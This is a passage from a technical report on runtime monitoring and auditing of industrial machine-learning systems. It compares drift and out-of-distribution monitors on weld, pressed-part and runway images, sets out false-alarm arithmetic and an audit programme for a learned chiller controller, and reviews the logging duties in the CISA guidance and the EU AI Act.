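Averaging scores over a batch makes the chart sensitive to small changes. With batches of 50 independent images, the standard deviation of the average is about a seventh of that for single images. A change that raises every score by 0.42 single-image standard deviations brings the typical batch average up to the control limit. If the scores are normally distributed, the same change raises the share of images above the original 97th percentile only from 3% to about 7%.

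Mascha tested the monitor on half of the weld photographs, using shifts and rotations that changed at random times until a simulated repair reset them.

| Method | Repairs | Good parts judged correctly | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 0 | 76.4% | 53.7% |
| Repairs at fixed intervals | 4 | 94.5% | 75.3% |
| Repairs at fixed intervals | 14 | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Alarm based on classifier confidence | 14 | 99.7% | 92.6% |
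| Alarm based on reconstruction error | 4 | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| Repair after every batch | 147 | 99.9% | 93.1% |
| No drift | – | 99.9% | 94.4% |

Four well-timed repairs worked almost as well as 147. Without repairs, the model missed nearly half of the defects. It also rejected about a quarter of the good parts, so a simple alarm on the reject rate would probably have caught drift this severe.

Mascha calls reconstruction error far superior to classifier confidence because it needed fewer repairs. This is an advantage, since many of the repairs stop the line. But the comparison did not hold the number of repairs equal, and a higher limit on the confidence score might have avoided some of the 14 repairs that classifier confidence needed. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the confidence alarm kept accuracy at 99.3%, compared with 98.2% for reconstruction error, but it needed 18 repairs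 instead of 4.

Another test added about 7,500 photographs from a second camera with different lighting and positioning. Accuracy, averaged over good and defective parts, was 79.6% when the model classified every image and 93.8% when it skipped those above the specification limit. Retraining on the first 500 rejected images raised accuracy to 92.6%, while retraining on randomly chosen images raised it to 89.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from labelling some of the new images, and using the monitor to select them added 3 percentage points.

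These tests used recorded images. Mascha also reports that the system has run on the live line for over a year and that repeated retraining cut misclassifications by several orders of magnitude, but gives no counts. Retraining recalculates both limits, so if engineers retrain on photographs taken through a dirty lens, the monitor will treat the dirt as normal.

### Simulated camera faults in a press shop

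In *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing*, Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues (2023), from the Fraunhofer research institute and the car maker Audi, looked for image changes caused by the camera and its lighting. Experts had told them that hardware problems, such as poor focus or lighting, cause most misclassifications in daily operation. Their data were 6,131 photographs of pressed car parts, 3,345 normal and 2,786 faulty, taken with three types of camera.

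Their monitor compares a batch of new photographs with the training photographs. It reduces each image to a list of features or to the classifier's output probabilities. It then calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing has changed, and raises an alarm if this is below 0.05. One of the two statistical tests, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution curves of the training and new images for each feature. This gives one p-value per feature. With *K* features, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/*K* to raise an alarm, because testing thousands of features at 0.05 would produce many false alarms. The other test compares all the features together.

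The team combined four ways of reducing the images with two tests, making eight versions of the monitor. None raised an alarm on unchanged photographs, although one random split of the data can't establish a false alarm rate. The team then simulated specks, two kinds of blur, random noise, underexposure and overexposure. The monitor detected the fault in 47 of the 48 combinations of version and fault. One of the versions that used the classifier's probabilities missed overexposure.

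Smaller batches were less reliable. The monitor detected random noise with 50 photographs but needed 600 to detect overexposure, using the classifier's probabilities and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend batches of at least 600, which take 50 minutes to collect at one part every five seconds. This minimum is also rough, because the p-value for overexposure fell from 0.55 with 500 photographs to 0.02 with 600, which suggests that chance played a large part.

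The monitor also raised an alarm on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data, and on a batch that contained only defective parts. The second alarm would be useful if a press started to produce scrap. But an operator who mistook it for a camera fault would look in the wrong place, since the camera and the model could both be working correctly.

Jin and colleagues left measuring whether any of these changes caused classification errors to future work. The monitor's weak response to overexposure may even be a good sign, because in that test it used only the classifier's probabilities. If those hardly changed, the classifier's decisions probably hardly changed either.

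### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's purpose is to catch wrong predictions. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs *x* for which *f(x) = Ω(x)*, where *f(x)* is the prediction and *Ω(x)* the true answer. A perfect monitor would reject everything outside this scope and accept everything inside it. A perfect OOD detector, however, would reject unfamiliar images that the model handles correctly and accept familiar images that it gets wrong.

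To find out how much this matters, they tested two neural networks on familiar images combined with 27 sets of unfamiliar ones. Some sets showed new kinds of object, others had changes in brightness or sharpness, and the rest contained alterations designed to fool the network. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. Even with new kinds of object, which the network could not classify correctly, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share with the other kinds of unfamiliar image.

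Guérin and colleagues also found that the ranking of six real monitors depended on whether they had to detect unfamiliar images or classifier errors. They concluded that engineers should fit a monitor only on training images that the classifier gets right. Doing so raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

The main argument for OOD detection is that true labels are often missing. On a production line, the true label of an accepted part may arrive months later as a customer complaint, or never. Guérin and colleagues say that errors are easy to count because researchers have labelled datasets, but that applies to the laboratory. An OOD detector needs only the training images, so it can work from the first day. It can also warn that a lamp is dimming before the model makes any mistakes.

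The two positions are closer than they may seem. Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a way of evaluating monitors, and the same Mahalanobis or confidence score can serve either purpose. In practice, the choice between them depends on whether a plant can get enough labels to measure errors. An inspector could supply these labels by rechecking a random sample of accepted parts, much like the random audit of grid outages. Hodge and colleagues include unfamiliar inputs, model uncertainty and unsafe outputs among the targets of OOD detection. This list is comprehensive, but it can hide the fact that a monitor good at finding one target may be poor at finding another.

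### A comparison on runway images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared the approaches on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Three members of the team also worked on the 2022 paper. They tested three monitors:

- A rule monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits of the landing approach that the system was designed for.
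- An OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any value is at the extremes of the training data.
- An error monitor uses values from the last layer before the model's output. It rejects a prediction if these values fall outside the ranges recorded for correct predictions.

On 2,212 computer-generated images, the model was wrong 20.2% of the time. The table gives the results as percentages of all images.

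| Monitor | Wrong predictions rejected | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Rule | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The error monitor caught about as many errors as the OOD monitor and rejected less than half as many correct predictions. The OOD monitor rejected 19.1% of the images and caught errors on 4.1% of all images, hardly better than the 3.9% expected from rejecting the same share at random. The error monitor caught errors on 4.0% of all images, nearly twice what random rejection at its own lower rate would have caught.

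Because the monitors' gains nearly add up, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, since the gains from three monitors that rejected images independently and at random would also nearly add up.

The results were very different when the researchers added noise, fog, blur or extra brightness to the images. With the mildest noise, the model was wrong on 31.9% of images. The OOD monitor rejected all of these, but it also rejected nearly all the images the model got right, leaving only 0.2% of all images in use. The error monitor caught errors on just 3.9% of images, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values it uses. With moderate frosted blur, the model was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the two monitors did about equally well, catching errors on 6.0% and 6.2% of images.

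An inspection line that rejects nearly every part has effectively stopped. That may be the right response to a broken flash, but not to slightly brighter light. Dario and colleagues recommend running the OOD monitor first, then the error monitor on the remaining images. They acknowledge that the monitors still reject too many correct predictions for use in safety-critical systems.

### Tests with seeded inputs

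In a seeded test, an auditor inserts known deviations and counts how often the monitor responds. The tests with shifted welds, simulated camera faults and noisy runway images were all seeded tests. Because the auditor knows the correct label of each seeded image, the same test can also check whether the classifier makes mistakes.

*ARGUS* (2026) describes a seeded test of monitors for particle-physics detectors, with 2,720 faulty records and 80 clean ones. Fixed limits caught 33.2% of the faults and a learned monitor caught 53.9%, with no false alarms from either. The fixed limits caught almost no faults except those they were written to catch. If the clean records are independent, the true false-alarm rate of either monitor could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence, which could be far too high for a monitor that checks every part. A seeded test therefore also needs many clean inputs.

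Drug makers already run seeded tests with physical products. European rules quoted in the trade publication PDA Letter call for testing automated inspection with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals during each batch. *Which Test Sets are used in the 100% Visual Inspection?* describes a functional test set that staff run before and after each batch. According to *Number of samples in PQ/validation of a fully automated 100% visual inspection*, the sets for approving a new machine contain about 20% defects, so they give the machine many more chances to miss one than an ordinary batch would. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* warns that interrupting a batch can mix test units with real products, and suggests testing within a batch mainly in specific situations, such as after maintenance. Suppliers to car makers have a similar duty to test error-proofing devices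 with real or simulated failures, according to the consultancy Advisera.

Those tests use defective products to check the inspection itself. To test an OOD monitor, an auditor also has to change the conditions under which the camera works:

1. Choose a deviation, such as a dimmer lamp, a smeared lens, a displaced camera or parts from a new supplier, and vary its strength.
2. Run known good and defective parts through the line at each strength.
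3. Record whether the monitor responds, how long it takes and how many parts the classifier gets wrong.
4. Remove the parts and their images afterwards, so that none reach a customer or the training data.

Suppose the classifier starts to fail when the lamp has lost 30% of its brightness. If the monitor responds at 10%, the operators have time to replace the lamp. If it responds only at 40%, the line will ship defects before anyone hears an alarm.

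Results from seeded tests may not carry over to natural changes. *SPARC* (2026) describes a method that recalibrates an inspection model with up to eight verified good parts from a new lot. The method brought broad improvements when the researchers created the change, but the improvements were smaller and mixed when the change was natural. *InCLAD* (2026) notes that public inspection datasets only partly reflect the variation on real lines, and that its own benchmark leaves out changes such as new inspection hardware and evolving quality standards. A plant can make its tests more realistic by keeping the photographs from every real fault, such as a failed flash, and running each new version of the monitor on them.

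## Records, alarm rates and legal duties in an audit programme

None of the methods in the six cases catches every failure, so an operator has to combine several and make sure staff can keep up with the alarms. The cost entries in this comparison are rough judgements, because few studies priced the methods they tested.

| Method | Failure caught | Evidence needed | Detection delay | Running cost | Blind spot |
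|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint checks | Rule violations | A written limit and an accurate sensor | Seconds to minutes | Very low | Waste within the limits |
| Ensemble disagreement | Actions or conditions with few records | Several trained models | None, because it comes before the action | Extra computing | Errors that all the models share |
| Multivariate statistics | Faults that a control loop masks | A record of normal operation | Minutes for a sudden fault, months for slow fouling | Low, plus refitting after changes | Faults already in the normal record |
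| OOD scores | Unfamiliar inputs | The training inputs | One reading for a gross change, a batch for a subtle one | Low, plus time spent on false alarms | Wrong decisions on familiar inputs |
| Error monitoring | Concept drift | The true outcome of each prediction | The wait for several outcomes | Low where meters exist | Faults that the model has learned as normal |
| Shadow running | Implausible decisions | Live inputs and a log of the decisions | None, because it comes before deployment | Weeks of staff time without savings | Feedback-induced shift |
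| Counterfactual baselines | Wasted energy | Energy and weather records from the old controller | Weeks to months | An accurate meter and regular refitting | Changes in how people use the building |
| Random audits | Any error that the slower check can recognise | A slower, trusted check of each sampled case | Until the next sample | High per case | Rare single cases and errors in the slower check |

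Constraint checks, ensemble disagreement and OOD scores don't require measured outcomes, so they can stop a decision before it reaches the plant. Error monitoring and energy baselines have to wait for those outcomes, and random audits have to wait for a slower calculation.

A second method adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. A supply thermometer that reads 2 °C low can pass nearly every check in the table, because most of them use its reading. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) lists design principles from a French research programme with more than 40 partners, including Airbus and Renault. One principle is that a monitor should not be able to fail for the same reason as the model it checks. In a chiller plant, that requires at least one instrument that the controller does not use.

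### False alarms at one decision every five minutes

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If a monitor flags 1% of sound decisions, it raises about 1,050 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common failures are. Suppose a failure affects 0.1% of decisions and the monitor flags 90% of those.

| | Decisions in a year | Flagged |
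|---|---|---|
| Affected by a failure | 105 | 95 |
| Sound | 105,015 | 1,050 |
| Total | 105,120 | 1,145 |

Only 95 of the 1,145 alarms, about 8%, are real. Technicians who find nothing in eleven out of twelve investigations will probably start to ignore the alarms. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. The agencies advise operators to find out how false positives compare with the base rate of true positives.

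Published test results can hide this problem, because tests usually contain far more faults than normal operation does. Kaakai and Raffi's monitor flags blurred or badly lit photographs of welds at a Renault plant. In an independent test on 11,000 images, it caught 90% of those with vertical motion blur, and 68% of its alarms were correct. The paper does not report how many images were blurred. If half were, the monitor also flagged about 42% of the sharp ones. At the same rates, on a line where only one image in a thousand was blurred, about one alarm in 500 would be correct.

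A stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are real but misses more affected decisions. If the scores of sound and affected decisions are normally distributed with the same spread, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the share of affected decisions caught from 90% to 70%. About 41% of the alarms are then real.

### Pooling alarms over time

Pooling can remove most false alarms without a stricter threshold, because real failures tend to last. If the 105 affected decisions come one after another, the failure lasts almost nine hours and produces many flags close together, while random false alarms are scattered over the whole year.

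Kaakai and Raffi also argue that persistent failures matter more than isolated ones. In their experience, a single wrong prediction rarely causes an accident in a well-designed industrial system, but a model that keeps failing may still be wrong when something else breaks. They propose combining three monitors, which check the present, a window of the recent past and the trend into the near future, but they had results only for the first.

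The table compares two ways of pooling the monitor's flags, assuming that false flags are independent.

| Alarm rule | False alarms | Delay when 90% of decisions are flagged | Delay when a slow drift doubles the flag rate to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | about 1,050 a year | about 5 minutes | Cannot distinguish the drift |
| At least 4 flags in one hour | about 1 in 25 years | 20 to 80 minutes | about 20 months |
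| At least 34 flags in one week | about 1 in 7 years | up to a week | usually one or two weeks |

The hourly count is good at detecting sudden failures but almost useless for detecting the drift. The weekly count detects the drift but may leave a sudden failure running for days. A plant can easily use both. Neither is suitable for detecting dangerous temperatures, so limit checks should still act on a single reading, or on two or three if the sensor is noisy.

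In practice, false alarms are rarely independent. One unusually hot afternoon might produce a dozen in a row. If all 1,050 came in runs of twelve, there would be about 88 runs a year, and the hourly rule would raise an alarm for each run. An engineer should therefore choose the counts by running the rule on a past year of sound operation, as for CUSUM.

### What to log at each decision

The following programme is for an imaginary plant with three chillers, a learned controller that acts every five minutes and a conventional controller as its fallback. It combines checks from the six cases, and nobody has tested the combination.

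At each decision, the program logs:

- the time, the controller in charge, and the versions of its model and its constraints
- the raw sensor readings, and the values the program used after filling gaps and removing errors
- the action the controller requested, the action left after the limits, and the action the equipment carried out
- the predicted power and temperatures, and the disagreement among the models
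- the flags from each monitor
- the measured power, flow and temperatures over the next 15 minutes

With 200 values per decision, a year's log contains about 21 million numbers and takes up less than 200 megabytes. The operator therefore doesn't need to delete old logs to save space, and an auditor needs the log from last July to judge the one from this July. The operator should also save a copy of every model that has run the plant, though one copy a month may be enough if the controller retrains daily.

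The staff keep a second log of their own work, such as cleaning a condenser, recalibrating a thermometer or relaxing a constraint, with a name and a reason for each entry. Engineers relaxed several constraints during the BCOOLER trials, and nobody could later judge the compliance rate without a log of such changes.

### Continuous checks and weekly samples

Some checks run all the time. Every five minutes, the program compares requests and readings with their limits and looks for missing or stuck sensors. When only one chiller is running, it also compares that chiller's thermometer with the one on the common supply pipe. Every hour, it counts the OOD and disagreement flags. Every day, it calculates the cooling delivered per unit of electricity and runs CUSUM on the errors of a frozen prediction model.

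The conventional controller runs the plant every eighth day, so the comparison day moves through the week. If the learned controller normally saves 10%, this reduces the average saving to 8.75%. The operator gets about 46 comparison days a year, spread over all seasons, and regular proof that the fallback works, but a small loss will still take months to detect.

Each week, the program randomly selects 60 of that week's 2,016 decisions. For each one, it uses the manufacturer's performance curves to estimate how much power other numbers of chillers would have used. The engineer counts a decision as wasteful if another choice would have met the limits with at least 5% less power. If the estimates are accurate and none of the 60 decisions is wasteful, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the week's decisions were wasteful.

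Reviewers can lose concentration when nearly every case is fine. At Renault, an inspector checked photographs of every weld, and almost all the welds were good. According to Kaakai and Raffi, the company developed its weld classifier partly because seeing so many good welds was likely to reduce the inspector's attention. The auditor could therefore add a few altered decisions to the 60, without telling the engineer which ones, and leave them out of the count.

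A technician also checks one instrument a week against a calibrated one, or about 50 a year. The supply thermometer needs checking every month because the whole plant depends on it.

### Unscheduled audits and reviewers

Some events should lead to an audit straight away:

| Event | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| New equipment, a cleaned condenser or a replaced sensor | Compares efficiency before and after, and updates the expected values in the model unit tests |
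| Retraining or a software change | Runs the unit tests, then compares the choices of the old and new models on the same recorded week |
| A new season, or weather or load beyond the records | Draws a larger random sample from the new conditions |
| A pooled alarm or a CUSUM alarm | Checks the sensors first, then samples decisions from the period of the alarm |

A controller that retrains every night would need an audit every day. A practical compromise is to test each new version automatically and have a person review the changes once a month, or sooner if the new model's choices differ by more than a set amount. The comparison should include a copy that is several months old, because small nightly changes can add up to a large change even when consecutive versions differ little.

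Once a quarter, the auditor tests the monitors with a seeded fault, for example by adding 1 °C to a copy of one thermometer's readings. The altered copy goes only to the monitors, never to the live controller. These tests show which faults the monitors miss and how long they take to detect the others.

The operators on duty respond to limit alarms, and the plant engineer reviews the weekly sample. Someone outside the controller team should read the records every quarter. The supplier is a poor choice, especially if its fee depends on the savings. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists what an operator needs to prove human oversight. The list includes a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened during abnormal behaviour.

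### When the fallback controller takes over

The program switches to the conventional controller immediately if a measured temperature exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance, or if the learned controller fails to produce a valid action. It also switches after an hourly pooled alarm, and the engineer investigates the same day. A weekly or CUSUM alarm starts an audit but leaves the learned controller running. The engineer switches off the learned controller if the audit finds no explanation within a week, or if days on the conventional controller show that the learned one no longer saves energy.

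Switching to the conventional controller too often wastes little energy compared with missing a failure. Suppose the plant draws 200 kW under the learned controller and 12% more under the conventional one. Each unnecessary day on the conventional controller wastes about 580 kWh. A silent failure that adds 15% to the plant's power for three months wastes about 65,000 kWh, more than a hundred times as much.

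A sensor fault needs different treatment because the conventional controller may use the same thermometer as the learned controller. If the cross-check between two thermometers fails, someone has to measure the water temperature before deciding which controller to trust. After any switch, the learned controller is restarted only when a named person has recorded the cause and approved the restart.

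### The joint guidance on operational technology

CISA published its guidance in December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre, the NSA and FBI, and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is for critical infrastructure, but its definition of operational technology includes building management systems, so its advice fits a chiller plant well.

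The agencies list model drift as a separate risk. They explain that models may become less accurate when they receive data unlike their original training data, or when a production process changes. They recommend monitoring with safe operating bounds that can reveal drift. They suggest that operators can move from checking fixed setpoints to detecting more complicated faults as they gain experience.

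The agencies advise operators to list their AI components and log the inputs and outputs of each. The log should identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that investigators can trace its decisions. In their example, a program that predicts when equipment will need maintenance keeps an audit trail of timestamps, inputs and outputs, and statistical process control flags outliers in the predicted downtime. That check would detect a sudden jump but could miss predictions that are consistently wrong.

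Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance based on the performance or safety of the AI's outputs. An operator can hardly set a performance threshold for a chiller controller without measuring how well it runs the plant, but the agencies give no numbers and do not specify how to measure performance.

They also recommend limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, and NSA (2025) repeats this for critical decisions. Nobody can sensibly approve 288 cooling decisions a day, so the guidance's other option is more practical for such systems. It is to bring in a person when a safety threshold, a different sensor or a change in the plant's state shows that one is needed.

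The agencies recommend that operators keep refining their models with new plant data to reduce false positives and false negatives, but this can train a model to treat a fault as normal. The guidance also calls for a record of a known good state, and a frozen model can be part of that record.

The document states that it imposes no requirements and does not override existing law. The agencies also point out that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary computer systems, so an operator may not find a more detailed standard for a plant.

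### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

The binding duties in the European Union's AI Act apply mainly to systems that it classifies as high-risk. One high-risk category covers the safety components of road traffic systems, utilities (electricity, gas, heating and water) and critical digital infrastructure. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a system falls into this category only if its deployer is also a company that a government has designated as a critical entity. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

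The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text, which excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that the EU narrowed the definition because the old one risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the danger justified.

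A learned controller that only saves energy, with independent protection against overheating, would probably not qualify as a safety component. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* support this reading. Software that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, while software that forecasts electricity demand is not, because other systems handle the core safety functions. The Commission also excludes a program that forecasts grid imbalances because it has no direct link to the harm, even though the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

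This last example is hard to reconcile with the exception for dangerous failures. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, seven weeks before the EU adopted the amendment, so the final wording may need to address it.

The Commission's examples also imply that a monitor could face stricter rules than the model it monitors. The Commission counts a program as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability, but it does not count a demand forecaster on the same grid as high-risk. Another example excludes grid anomaly detection when a human operator checks the results, and it is not obvious how that case differs from the high-risk one.

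The amendment moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. These exclude the articles on logs, deployer monitoring and post-market monitoring, so a learned safety component in a factory machine will mostly fall under machinery law.

### Logging and monitoring duties, and their dates

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 16, quoted in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's technical requirements, which include automatic logging.

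The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's part. A deployer must:

- monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use
- ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as far as it controls them
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months
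- suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if there is reason to think that it presents a risk

Six months of logs is not enough to audit slow drift, because an auditor working in July would have no logs from the previous summer. The phrase about the system's purpose could justify keeping logs for longer, but a deployer who wants to delete old logs can point to the six-month minimum.

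After selling a system, providers must also actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The European Commission's *Recital 155* gives one reason for this duty, which is that some systems continue to learn.

The provider needs a written monitoring plan. The earlier law, which Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* reproduces, required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. The amendment requires the Commission only to issue guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027.

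Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for safety components of regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The postponement does not mention the monitoring duty in Article 72, but that duty can hardly apply before the rules that define high-risk systems do.

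Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended article does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. The answer could determine whether the Act ever applies to a controller that retrains every day.

### When a clean rule log is enough

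An operator's complete log might show no broken limits in a year. That could satisfy some provisions of these texts but not others.

| Provision | Would a clean rule log be enough? |
|---|---|
| Joint guidance: log inputs and outputs | No, because a list of limit checks leaves out most inputs. A full decision log would be enough. |
| Joint guidance: thresholds for returning to non-AI control | For the safety thresholds only. The performance thresholds need other evidence. |
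| Joint guidance: know the rates of false positives and false negatives | No. Estimating missed failures takes seeded tests or random audits. |
| AI Act, Article 26: monitor according to the instructions | Probably yes, if the instructions mention only limits. |
| AI Act, Article 26: representative input data | No, but a comparison of inputs would be enough, even if the decisions were wrong. |
| AI Act, Article 26: keep logs for six months | Yes, if the system generates no other logs. |
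| AI Act, Article 72: analyse performance over the system's lifetime | Probably not, since a system can respect every limit and still perform worse each year. |

Article 72 comes closest to a legal duty to look for silent failure. But it applies to the provider, who may be far from the plant and depend on the operator for data. It also doesn't specify whether the evidence must come from outside the controller, so a provider could compare predicted and measured temperatures for years without noticing that the thermometer is wrong.

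If the instructions for use tell the deployer to check the supply thermometer every month and compare energy use with a baseline, Article 26 makes those checks a legal duty. A buyer can ask for such instructions before signing the contract. The joint guidance similarly advises operators to negotiate for control over when they can disable AI features, and for notice if the supplier finds that the AI can take inappropriate action.

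Wasted energy is almost entirely outside the Act. A chiller controller that uses a fifth more electricity than it should endangers nobody, so the waste would not make it high-risk. The joint guidance covers such losses by recommending performance indicators and regular reviews, but it does not legally require anyone to measure them.

### What operators actually do

There is little evidence on everyday practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 academic publications and 36 from other sources, such as company blogs and white papers. It found that monitoring of accuracy and drift was more mature than monitoring of fairness and similar concerns. The literature often overlooked the difficulties practitioners face, and there were few automated tools that users could adapt to their own systems.

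Naveed and colleagues also note that true outcomes are often unavailable while a system runs, so engineers use changes in the inputs or predictions as a substitute for measured accuracy. Chiller plant operators can often measure accuracy directly, because the plant's meters record power within minutes. An operator who adopts a general-purpose drift monitor and ignores the meters would give up the more useful evidence.

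Because the review covers the literature on monitoring and did not survey plants, it cannot show how many operators check their thermometers or keep an old copy of a model. The IAPP article describes a related weakness among companies preparing for the AI Act, whose teams often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. This is a practitioner's observation and is not based on a count.

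The six cases provide a few more examples, probably from operators more careful than most. New England's forecasters ran a frozen model every week during the pandemic, and drug makers regularly send known defects through their inspection machines. Both routines compare a system with evidence it did not produce. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa have not published enough about monitoring at the Yokkaichi column to show whether the plant has a comparable routine.
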